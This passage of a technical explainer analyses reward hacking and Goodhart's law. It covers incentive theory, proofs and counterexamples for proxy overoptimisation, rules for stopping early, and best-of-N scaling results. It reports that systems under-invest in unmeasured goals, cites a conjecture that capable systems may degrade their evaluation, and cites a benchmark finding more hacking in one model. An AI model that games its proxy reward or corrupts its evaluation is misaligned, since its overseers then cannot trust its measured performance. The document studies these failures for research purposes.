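The two tasks in these cases are *substitutes*, meaning that more effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. If it makes the other less costly instead, the tasks are *complements*, k is negative, and the employer should pay more than the measured task alone would justify. With k = −0.5, the best rate is 1.5.

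Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that a fixed wage can be best even when a good measure of one task exists. In their example, a building contractor's punctuality is measurable but attention to detail is not, and the job is worthless without attention to detail. If effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on the other, any bonus for punctuality draws all the effort away from detail. The result assumes the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus.

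Baker (1992) concluded in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that pay based on something other than the employer's objective generally gives workers imperfect incentives, even if they don't mind risk. How imperfect the incentives are depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI training, with the designer as the employer and the AI system as the worker. They start from five axioms:

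1. The quality of the system's output has N dimensions, with N at least 2.
2. The evaluation produces only K signals, with K less than N.
3. The system responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has a finite amount of effort to divide between the dimensions.
5. With T tools, N is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact (unrelated to the pay rate above).

They also assume that effort has diminishing returns and that the system behaves as if it gave each dimension the weight

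λ · (weight in the evaluation) + (1 − λ) · (true weight).

λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's own goals, drives behaviour. Unmeasured dimensions have zero weight in the evaluation.

Suppose two dimensions matter equally, quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. The evaluation gives the first dimension its true weight of 1 and ignores the second, and λ is one half. The system's weights are then 1 and 0.5, so it puts 80% of its effort into the first dimension, when the ideal is 50%. Total quality is 1.34 instead of 1.41, a loss of 5.1%.

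Wang and Huang prove that whenever the ideal allocation and the system's own allocation both give some effort to every dimension, the system puts too little into each unmeasured dimension, and total quality falls short of the ideal. The result compares the system's allocation with the best possible use of the effort, so it does not show that training makes the system worse than it was before.

They also define a *distortion index*, the system's weight for a dimension divided by its true weight, to predict hacking before deployment. According to their first corollary, when all dimensions have the same returns to effort, a measured dimension gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. This is wrong, because whether a dimension gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions. If the evaluation weight in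 the example drops to 0.9, the measured dimension has an index of 0.95 but still gets 78% of the effort, well above the ideal 50%.

### Do more tools make hacking worse?

The fifth axiom concerns agents that use many tools. The number of pairs of tools grows roughly as the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang prove that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that square, the share of dimensions that the evaluation covers tends to zero. But coverage can still be well above zero with many tools. Suppose 10% of pairs interact, the number of dimensions, N, is as small as the axiom allows, and the designer can run five checks per tool. The checks can then cover every dimension with 10 tools, 84% with 100 tools and 10% with 1,000.

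Wang and Huang then conclude that hacking becomes steadily more severe. They assume in their proof that the loss grows as coverage falls, which their earlier result does not establish. Whether the loss grows depends on how the evaluation weights the dimensions it measures, and the axioms do not determine this. With 100 equally important dimensions, and λ and the returns to effort as before, suppose first that each measured dimension has a weight of 1. The loss is then 5.1% when the evaluation covers 50 dimensions but 0.5% when it covers one, because a single measured dimension draws little effort away from the other 99. If the evaluation instead spreads a total weight of 100 over whatever it measures, the same drop in coverage raises the loss from 11% to 80%.

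An experiment could give the same model more tools and measure whether quality drops on dimensions that the evaluation ignores. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that use tools and finds much more hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, than in its sibling DeepSeek-V3. Because that comparison varies the training rather than the tools, it doesn't show the effect of adding tools.

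Wang and Huang make two further claims with less support. They argue from intuition alone that better evaluation and better internalised goals reinforce each other, and they conjecture that, above some level of capability, systems start to degrade the evaluation itself.

### Is the loss inevitable?

Having fewer signals than dimensions does not make reward hacking inevitable, although Wang and Huang call it a structural inevitability. Their second axiom allows a single score (K = 1) that equals total quality, and a system that maximises this score divides its effort ideally. The distortion comes from the additional assumption that the evaluation gives some dimensions no weight. In practice a designer is unlikely to find the perfect score, but that is a problem of accuracy, which adding more signals does not necessarily solve.

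The loss can also disappear if maintaining the omitted attribute uses none of the shared resource. Suppose the limit in the logarithm example applies only to a, which can be at most 10, while b stays at 1 unless something disturbs it. The robot gains nothing by lowering b and can finish at (10, 1), with a true utility of 2.30. But the proxy gives it no reason to protect b, so it may still lower b by accident. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude this case by making every attribute use some of the shared resource. Wang and Huang exclude it by assuming that a dimension has zero quality without effort.

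It can also help if the proxy stops rewarding increases in an attribute past some point. A reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS called it unjustified to assume that true utility always rises with every attribute. People can have enough of something. If the proxy stops rising at a = 5, an efficient robot stops at (5, 1) and leaves b alone.

The omitted attribute may also rise with the measured one. Suppose the robot divides 10 units of resource between a and b, and each unit it spends on a also adds a fixed amount to b. A robot that maximises a spends all 10 units on a, which also raises b.

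| Added to b per unit spent on a | Final state | True utility | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | Falls without limit | 3.22 |
| 0.1 | (10, 1) | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| 0.5 | (10, 5) | 3.91 | 3.91 |

Even a weak link prevents the unlimited fall, because b can no longer approach zero while a is high. With a strong enough link, the incomplete proxy leads to the best possible outcome. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the distortion but maintain that some under-investment remains unless the link is perfect. The last row is a counterexample to their claim, because the robot could still raise b separately, but even a designer who cared about both attributes would spend all 10 units on a.

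## Why does the true reward often rise and then fall?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot raises true utility while it has spare resources and lowers it once they run out. In reinforcement learning, the true return can also rise and then fall as training optimises the proxy harder, even in environments with no shared resource. This pattern is called a *Goodhart curve*. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it through the geometry of visit counts. Training can raise the proxy return freely until it has driven the probability of some action to zero. After that, it has fewer ways to raise the proxy return, and the remaining ones may lower the true return.

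### The set of visit counts is a polytope

Visit counts lie in a flat subspace (see the proof of Theorem 1). They also cannot be negative, which limits them to one side of a flat boundary for each state and action. Every point that remains is the visit counts of some policy, and these points form a *convex polytope*, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions. "Convex" means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

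Each wall consists of the policies that never take a particular action in a particular state. If every policy visits every state, the interior consists of the policies that give every action a positive probability, and the corners are the deterministic policies.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that every policy's visit counts are a mixture of the corners by subtracting the visit counts of one deterministic policy at a time. In the two-state environment, a policy that tosses a coin at every step has visit counts (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), in the order stay in 0, move from 0 to 1, move from 1 to 0, stay in 1. The policy "stay put" has visit counts (1, 0, 0, 1), and subtracting half of these leaves (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). This is half the visit counts of "switch every time", so the coin-tossing policy is an equal mixture of the two. In general, they subtract a multiple of a deterministic policy's visit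 counts just large enough to bring some count to zero, then repeat with what is left.

Returns are linear in the visit counts, so maximising a reward means finding the point of the polytope furthest in the reward's direction. Some corner always achieves the maximum. Whether the true return rises and then falls depends on the route training takes to that corner.

### From the interior to a wall

Karwowski and colleagues model training as *steepest ascent*. The process moves in a straight line in whichever available direction raises the proxy return fastest. When it reaches a boundary, it switches to the best direction still available, and it stops when no available direction raises the proxy return.

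Suppose a polygon has corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2). The proxy return is y, so its direction is (0, 1), and the true return is x + y. Training starts at (1, 0.5).

| Point | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), the start | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1.5), where the path meets the top wall | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| (0, 2), the proxy's optimum | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1), the true optimum | 1 | 3 |

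The path first goes straight up, which raises y and leaves x unchanged. At (1, 1.5) it meets the edge between (2, 1) and (0, 2), along which x + 2y = 4. From there it can raise y only by moving left along the edge, which lowers x by two units for each unit of y gained. The true return therefore falls from 2.5 to 2.0, although the proxy return rises throughout.

The true return always rises at first if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees and the start is in the interior. Every direction is available there, so the path follows the proxy's direction. For each unit of distance, the true return changes by the length of the true reward times the cosine of the angle, which is positive below 90 degrees. The angle is measured within the flat subspace, as in the proof of Theorem 1, and is 45 degrees in the polygon.

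The guarantee does not apply when training starts on a wall. If training starts at (2, 1), the true optimum, it moves along the top wall and the true return falls from 3 to 2 without rising first.

### The same curve in the two-state environment

A real Markov decision process can have the same kind of path. In the two-state environment, let the true reward be (0, 3, 2, 2) and the proxy be (0, 3, 2, 3), which gives too much reward for staying in state 1. Steepest ascent from the coin-tossing policy has two stages.

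| Policy | Probability of leaving state 0 | Probability of staying in state 1 | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tossing, the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Where the path meets the wall | 1 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| "Always go to 1", the proxy's optimum | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |

In the first stage, the policy mainly reduces how often it stays in state 0, which earns nothing under either reward. Once it never stays there, it can raise the proxy return only by staying in state 1 more often. This lowers the true return, because staying in state 1 earns no more than leaving it and gives up the chance to earn 3 by moving from state 0 back to state 1. The best policy, "switch every time", has a true return of 5.

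The proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) instead underrates staying in state 1, and optimising it causes no fall in the true return. From the same start, the true return rises to 4.875 at the wall and then to 5. Yet this proxy is slightly further from the true reward, at an angle of 22 degrees compared with 20 for the other proxy. A smaller angle generally makes a fall less likely, but the outcome also depends on which walls the path meets and which way it turns there.

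### When does a wall cause a fall?

Scale the proxy and true rewards to length 1 and call their directions p and t. Let n be the direction of length 1 that points straight out through the wall. After meeting the wall, the path follows the part of p that runs along it, which is p − (p · n)n. The true return falls along the wall exactly when

t · p < (p · n)(t · n).

Since t · n is at most 1, this requires t · p to be less than p · n, so the true reward must be at a larger angle to the proxy than n is. In the polygon, n points in the direction (1, 2), 26.6 degrees from the proxy, while the true reward is 45 degrees from the proxy. If the true return were ax + y, with a positive, it would fall along the wall only when a is above 0.5, which is when the angle between the two rewards exceeds 26.6 degrees.

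A larger angle makes a fall possible but not certain. In the table, only the true return changes, while the polygon, start and proxy stay the same.

| True return | Angle to the proxy | At the start | At the wall | At the proxy's optimum | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 45° | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | Rises, then falls |
| y − x | 45° | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Rises throughout |
| x − y | 135° | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | Falls throughout |
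| −2x − y | 117° | −2.5 | −3.5 | −2 | Falls, then rises |

The first two true rewards are at the same angle to the proxy, but sliding left lowers one and raises the other. The same four shapes occur outside this geometry. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Khalaf and colleagues found them in 2025 while analysing methods that optimise a proxy at inference time (when a trained model is in use).

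A small change in the proxy can also switch the outcome. If the true return is x + y and the proxy's direction is (0.6, 1), the path turns right at the top wall and finishes at the true optimum, with a true return of 3. If the direction is (0.4, 1), the path turns left and finishes at (0, 2), with a true return of 2. The two proxies lie on either side of the wall's direction n, so they have different best corners. Karwowski and colleagues describe the same jump in a two-state example, where the proxy farther from the true reward produces a Goodhart curve. They call this proxy the closer one, but in their reward tables the other proxy lies halfway between it and the true reward.

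### Why does each new wall add risk?

Most polytopes have many walls, and the path can change direction at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next. If the second of two segments were steeper than the first, a straight line from the start of the first to the end of the second would also be steeper than the first. The polytope is convex, so that line would stay inside it, and steepest ascent would have followed it instead. In the polygon, the rate is 1 on the way up and 0.45 along the wall.

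A lower rate means a larger angle between the path and the proxy's direction. Call this angle β, and let θ be the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The path's angle to the true reward is at most β + θ, so the true return can fall only if β + θ exceeds 90 degrees. On the first segment β is zero, so the true return rises at first if θ is below 90 degrees. Each turn either increases β or leaves it unchanged. In the polygon, β is 63 degrees along the top wall and θ is 45, so a fall is possible. With the two-state proxy (0, 3, 2, 1), β is 61 degrees and θ is 22, which rules out a fall. A designer can use the same comparison to decide when to stop training.

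As β grows, true return would fall along the current segment for more of the possible true rewards at angle θ. But if all directions are equally likely and θ is below 90 degrees, the chance of a fall on any one segment never exceeds one half. On a path with many segments, true return has many chances to fall, but it can also rise again.

Marklund and colleagues proved that, no matter how little information about the true reward a designer can give, optimising some proxy improves on the present situation if the system doing so is weak enough.

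### Does training really follow this path?

Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to roughly follow steepest ascent, because both move in directions that raise the return. The best theoretical support for this concerns *natural policy gradient*, which also climbs as steeply as it can but uses a different measure of the distance between policies. This measure compares the policies' action probabilities in each state and gives more weight to states that the policy visits often. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*, showed that an idealised version of this method, with infinitely small steps, follows a smooth path of ascent inside the polytope.

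*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) identifies the policies on this path. Suppose a system receives a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random its policy's choice of actions is, on top of its reward. A very large bonus makes the best policy almost uniformly random. As the bonus shrinks to zero, the best policy moves towards one that maximises the reward alone. Natural policy gradient passes through exactly these policies if it starts from the uniformly random policy.

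This path never reaches a wall, because no action's probability falls to zero, so it bends gradually instead of turning sharply. With the proxy (0, 3, 2, 3) in the two-state environment, the true return still rises from 3.5 to a peak of about 4.6 and then falls to 4.5. The peak is lower than the 4.75 reached by steepest ascent because the policy starts earlier to favour staying in state 1.

The 90-degree rule also changes. The *advantage* of an action is the expected gain from taking it once before returning to the current policy. Müller and Cayci's formulas imply that the true return rises at first if the product of an action's advantages under the proxy and true rewards is positive on average, weighting each action by how often the policy takes it. Proxy errors about behaviour that the policy rarely tries therefore matter little at first, but they matter more as training makes that behaviour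 common.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a similar concern in the comments on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of the work on the forum LessWrong. He argued that Goodhart's law is about proxies that break down completely in new circumstances, not proxies that are slightly inaccurate everywhere. When the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the number of dead snakes no longer had anything to do with what the British wanted. One of the paper's authors replied that the angle between rewards gives equal weight to all states and actions, including rare ones. Two rewards can therefore seem close in everyday behaviour and still be far apart by this measure. The angle can take the snake farms into account, but a designer who has seen only ordinary snake-catching cannot easily estimate it.

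Another commenter thought that reinforcement learning on language models is probably extremely unlike steepest ascent in the polytope. Training a language model in one situation can alter its behaviour in others, as it can for a cleaning robot that uses one neural network for all three rooms. The geometric argument shows that Goodhart curves can arise without such complications, but it does not predict when a language model will show one.

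### How often does the true return fall?

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is in four families of small environments.

| Family | Task | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Move around a square grid, where two opposite corners end the task | 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 |
| Cliff | Cross a grid to the far corner, with a 50% chance of slipping whenever a move passes next to the cliff | 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 |
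| RandomMDP | Move between states with random transition probabilities | 2 to 512 states, 2 to 4 actions |
| TreeMDP | Go down a branching tree, where half the end points finish the task and half lead back to the top | 2 to 9 levels |

They also varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99. For each environment they drew two reward functions at random and set between 10% and 90% of the values to zero. One of the two served as the true reward. The proxies were ten blends of the form

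(1 − t) · (true reward) + t · (other reward),

with t between 0 and 1. Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so the blends range from nearly perfect proxies to nearly unrelated ones.

For each proxy, they used two methods to compute policies at 27 levels of optimisation pressure. The first reduced the entropy bonus step by step. The second, *Boltzmann rationality*, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the best proxy return available after taking that action. The policy is nearly random when α is large and almost always takes the action with the highest Q when α is close to zero.

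They rescaled the true returns to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. The size of the drop is then the highest true return at any level of pressure minus the true return at maximum pressure. A curve that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and ends at 0.6 has a drop of 0.1. (The 2023 preprint prints this formula with the opposite sign, which Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in the published version of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, corrected in the main definition.)

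The drop was above zero in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. It occurred in various kinds of environment, and the choice between the two measures of pressure made little difference. The 19.3% may include some curves that fell from the start, since these also have a positive drop.

Most of the drops were small. In follow-up experiments on random environments, Karwowski and colleagues changed one feature at a time:

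- **Distance from the true reward.** More distant proxies had larger drops, with a correlation of 0.29, and their true return tended to peak earlier.
- **Discount factor.** Systems that gave more weight to later rewards had slightly larger drops. The fitted average, which includes runs without a drop, grew from 0.3% of the range to 1.0% as the discount factor went from 0 to 1.
- **Number of actions.** Karwowski and colleagues call this effect surprisingly significant, but the correlation was only −0.06.
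- **Number of states.** This had no statistically significant effect.

The experiment shows that Goodhart curves arise without deliberate design, and the link with distance agrees with the geometry. The 19.3% depends on the mix of environments and on how the proxies were spread between the true reward and a random one, so it does not estimate how often real systems behave this way. The 30,400 points also provide much less independent evidence than 30,400 separate trials would, because they come from only about 1,520 combinations of an environment and a pair of rewards, each used with ten proxies and two measures of pressure.

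The environments were small enough to compute the policies directly from known transition probabilities, without neural networks or learning from samples. The proxies were also blends of the true reward with random numbers, which real proxies are not. A designer's mistakes may cluster in particular situations, such as the omitted kitchen in the cleaning example, and could make the true return fall more or less often than random errors do. Estimating how often the true return falls in real systems requires measurements on those systems, such as the language model curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023).

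## Can optimisation be stopped before the true reward falls?

A designer who knows roughly how far a proxy is from the true reward can work out when to stop training. As the previous section showed, the true return can fall along a segment of the training path only if β, the path's angle to the proxy, and θ, the proxy's angle to the true reward, add up to more than 90 degrees. The designer can calculate β from the proxy and the policies, but θ depends on the unknown true reward. Karwowski and colleagues show that an upper bound on θ is enough to decide when to stop.

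### A stopping rule based on the angle

Call the length of the proxy's direction within the flat subspace of visit counts its *size*. The proxy return gained per unit of distance is this size times cos β. Since β + θ stays within 90 degrees exactly when cos β is at least sin θ, training can continue as long as

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) ≥ sin θ · (size of the proxy).

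Optimisation should stop before the first step that fails the condition, because at least one true reward within the bound ranks the policy after that step below the one before it. If every step meets the condition, the true return never falls. The condition applies to any two policies, so the guarantee does not depend on steepest ascent.

The printed theorem allows bounds of up to 180 degrees, but it holds only up to 90. Beyond 90 degrees the sine decreases, so a bound of 135 degrees would give the same threshold as one of 45. The paper's pseudocode also reverses the inequality, which would end training before the first step.

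In the polygon from the previous section, the proxy return is y and the proxy's size is 1. The path first goes straight up, gaining 1 per unit of distance, which meets the condition for any bound up to 90 degrees. It then follows the top wall from (1, 1.5) to (0, 2), gaining 0.5 over a distance of 1.118, or 0.447 per unit. With a bound of 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.707, so training stops on reaching the wall. With a bound of 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.342, so training continues to (0, 2). The bound at which training switches from continuing to stopping is about 26.6 degrees. If the true return is x + y, which is 45 degrees from the proxy, stopping at the wall gives a true return of 2.5, compared with 2 at (0, 2).

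The rule also works for both proxies in the two-state environment if the designer knows their angles. The proxy (0, 3, 2, 3), at 20 degrees, gains 0.53 per unit along the wall, which is below its threshold of 0.84, so training stops at a true return of 4.75, before the return falls to 4.5. The proxy (0, 3, 2, 1), at 22 degrees, gains 1.07, which is above its threshold of 0.82, so training continues to the best policy.

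### In what sense is the rule optimal?

According to Corollary 1 of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule selects the policy on the path with the highest worst-case true return. A policy's worst case is its lowest return under any true reward that has a given size and lies within the angle bound.

The polygon shows that this needs a correction. The table uses a bound of 45 degrees and true rewards of size 1.

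| Stopping point | Lowest possible gain over the start | Lowest possible return |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5), at the wall | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| (0, 2), the proxy's optimum | 0.35 | 1.41 |

The rule's choice is best for the gain over the starting policy, but not for the return itself. The gain is the more sensible comparison here because the angle limits how much the true return can change between policies, but not its value at the starting policy.

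Karwowski and colleagues also propose searching all policies instead of stopping somewhere on one path. For a proxy of size 1, their Proposition 4 maximises

(distance along the proxy's direction) − tan θ · (distance sideways).

A larger bound penalises sideways movement more heavily. Every local maximum of the objective is also a global one, so a search can't get stuck at an inferior policy. The result again depends on the point from which distances are measured. In the polygon, with a bound of 45 degrees, measuring from the starting policy leads to (1, 1.5), the same answer as the stopping rule, while measuring from zero, as in the paper, leads to (0, 2).

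### The price of stopping early

In the small environments described in the previous section, the stopping rule prevented every drop in true return, but it also gave up a lot of true reward.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| RandomMDP | 10% | 0.1% |
| TreeMDP | 20% | 10% |
| Gridworld | 29% | 21% |
| Gridworld with one penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Cliff | 44% | 44% |

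These figures are for training with an entropy bonus, and the results for Boltzmann rationality are similar. The loss is large because the rule stops as soon as *any* true reward within the bound would fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. For example, if the true return in the polygon is y − x, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, stopping at the wall gives a true return of 0.5, while continuing would give 2.

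Stopping early sometimes helped. Among the runs in which full optimisation made the true return drop, the average loss from stopping early shrank as the drop grew. The fitted line reaches zero at a drop of about 21% of the range of true returns. Most drops were smaller than that, so the stopping rule is better suited to a designer who cannot accept any fall than to one who wants the highest average return.

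The guarantee holds only if the bound is at least as large as the real angle, though a bound that is too high reduces the reward gained. In the polygon example, if the designer assumes 20 degrees and the real angle is 45, training continues to (0, 2), as it would without a stopping rule.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest that developers who learn a proxy from data may be able to derive a bound from the learning method and the amount of data. Developers with an expensive way to measure the true reward, such as expert judgement, could estimate the angle directly. They could also optimise until the rule requires them to stop, use new measurements to improve the proxy and tighten the bound, and then continue. This process reaches the best policy if the estimates eventually become exact. But an estimate based on ordinary behaviour can miss errors in situations absent from the data, and visit counts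 are hard to estimate in large environments.

A simpler approach is to track performance on a separate evaluation. *EvalStop* (2026), a method for computing platforms that run many training jobs at once, ends a job after k consecutive falls in its evaluation score and keeps the best saved version. This doesn't require an angle, but the evaluation only approximates the true reward. If scores can recover after k consecutive falls, the method will also end some runs too early.

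### Can the curve turn more than once?

This question is easier to answer for best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses. Increasing N optimises the proxy harder without any training. Only the order of the proxy scores matters, so we can replace each score with its *rank* u, the share of the base policy's responses that score lower. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chosen response has a rank of at most u with probability uᴺ.

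Suppose the true reward equals the rank up to 0.9, then falls in a straight line to 0 at rank 1. The expected true reward of the chosen response is 9(1 − 0.9ᴺ)/(N + 1).

| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Choosing the response with the highest proxy reward from a few samples helps because most responses the proxy ranks highly are good. With 100 samples, the chosen response nearly always comes from the top tenth of the proxy's ranking, and usually from the very top, where the proxy is most misleading.

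Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state that the expected true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or has exactly one turning point. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- Stronger selection shifts probability towards higher ranks, so that the ratio of the new probability to the old one rises with rank.
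- The rate at which the logarithm of the probability changes with selection strength also rises with rank.
- The true reward is bounded.

Best-of-N satisfies the first two conditions, but the third is too weak. Suppose the true reward is 1 for ranks below 0.5 and for ranks from 0.9 to 0.99, and 0 for all other ranks. The expected true reward is then 0.5ᴺ − 0.9ᴺ + 0.99ᴺ.

| N | 1 | 3 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
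| Expected true reward | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The curve falls, rises and falls again. The proof relies on a theorem by Karlin that limits how many times an average can change sign when the function being averaged stays fixed. In the proof, that function changes with the selection strength, so the theorem doesn't apply.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that the curve has a single peak if the true reward rises and then falls with proxy rank, which is a stronger condition. The gain from drawing one more sample is a weighted sum of the true reward's slopes across ranks, with weight uᴺ(1 − u) at rank u. As N grows, the weights at high ranks, where the true reward falls, grow relative to those at low ranks, where it rises. So once an extra sample stops helping, no later one can help. More generally, the curve changes direction at most as many times as the true reward does as rank increases.

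Even if the true reward on each prompt has a single peak, the average over prompts can rise and fall more than once. This can happen if easy prompts peak early and hard prompts peak late. *Whether or Where?* recommends examining prompts separately, or in groups, in such cases.

### Finding the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues find the best N with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs true-reward scores for a sample of responses, perhaps from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to ranks and looks for the selection strength at which the expected true reward stops changing. For best-of-N, this means solving

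∫ r(u) · (1 + N · ln u) · uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is the true reward at rank u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. In the example with a peak at rank 0.9, the solution is about 4.05, which rounds to 4. If the curve turns more than once, the equation has several solutions, and one of them may be a minimum.

The algorithm also works for *soft best-of-N*, which picks one of the N responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). This method can draw many samples without always picking the highest-scoring one. At the best λ, the true reward and the proxy rank have zero covariance among the selected responses, so favouring higher ranks slightly more would not increase the true reward.

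Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy they had deliberately made wrong for the highest-scoring responses. When the proxy was wrong about the top 5%, soft selection with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, starting at around 50 samples. They then trained small proxy reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which served as the true reward. In runs where the true reward rose and then fell, they could reach the peak by choosing N or λ well. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was not to select at all.

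### When wrong answers have more variable scores

When answers are either right or wrong, the turning point depends on the spread of scores within each group. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If a group's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of N scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log N). As N grows, the standard deviation comes to matter more than the mean.

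If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy therefore rises and then falls towards zero. Setting the two maxima equal gives a rough turning point:

N* = exp[(μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_correct)²)].

If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, N* is about 7 when the means differ by 1 and about 3,000 when they differ by 2. A small error in the estimated scores can therefore make a large difference to the recommended number of samples. The formula gives the point at which the wrong answers catch up, which is close to the best N but not exactly equal.

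Yano and colleagues used several reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had larger variance. This combination leads to a fall in accuracy, which occurred at large N in some settings.

The stopping rule doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. After at least 32 samples, it fits two normal distributions to the scores, assumes the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers, and stops once the number of samples reaches the estimated N*. With a reward model that was especially prone to hacking, this improved accuracy and saved computation on the datasets where accuracy would otherwise have fallen. It did not improve accuracy on the others. The rule can treat wrong answers as correct if the reward model gives them higher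 scores on average.

### Measured curves in language models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as a language model optimises a learned proxy. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on preference labels from this model, then optimised them by best-of-N sampling and by reinforcement learning.

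They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence* from the initial policy, which is the average, over the new policy's responses, of log(new probability / initial probability). It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N, whatever the model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the initial true reward set to zero, the curves were close to

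best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-N peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

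Larger proxies led to higher peaks in the true reward. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the measurements to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's judgements served as the true reward, the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

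Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and the designer learns about them only through M pairwise comparisons. If K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

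σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

A small K limits how far the policy can favour good responses, and a small M limits how well the designer can identify them. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow roughly as log(pM). With p = 1, log(pM) is about 6.4 for M = 600 comparisons and 12.6 for M = 300,000.

The experiments on the effect of data used a true reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. As the amount of data, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward grew roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the preference labels were noisy, log M fit slightly better than √(log M). For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(log M) fit significantly better than all three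 alternatives.

Either way, data bring steeply diminishing returns. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The theory explains the height of the peak but not the fall after it, because the proof uses an ideal proxy that lacks some of the errors real proxies can have. This proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward.

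Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so the divergence at which the true reward peaks under one method is a poor guide to where it peaks under the other. Gao and colleagues also subtracted a KL penalty from the proxy reward during reinforcement learning. At any given divergence, the true reward was no higher than without the penalty, so the penalty acted much like stopping early. They cautioned that this finding could depend heavily on their training settings.

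## Does staying close to a trusted policy guarantee improvement?

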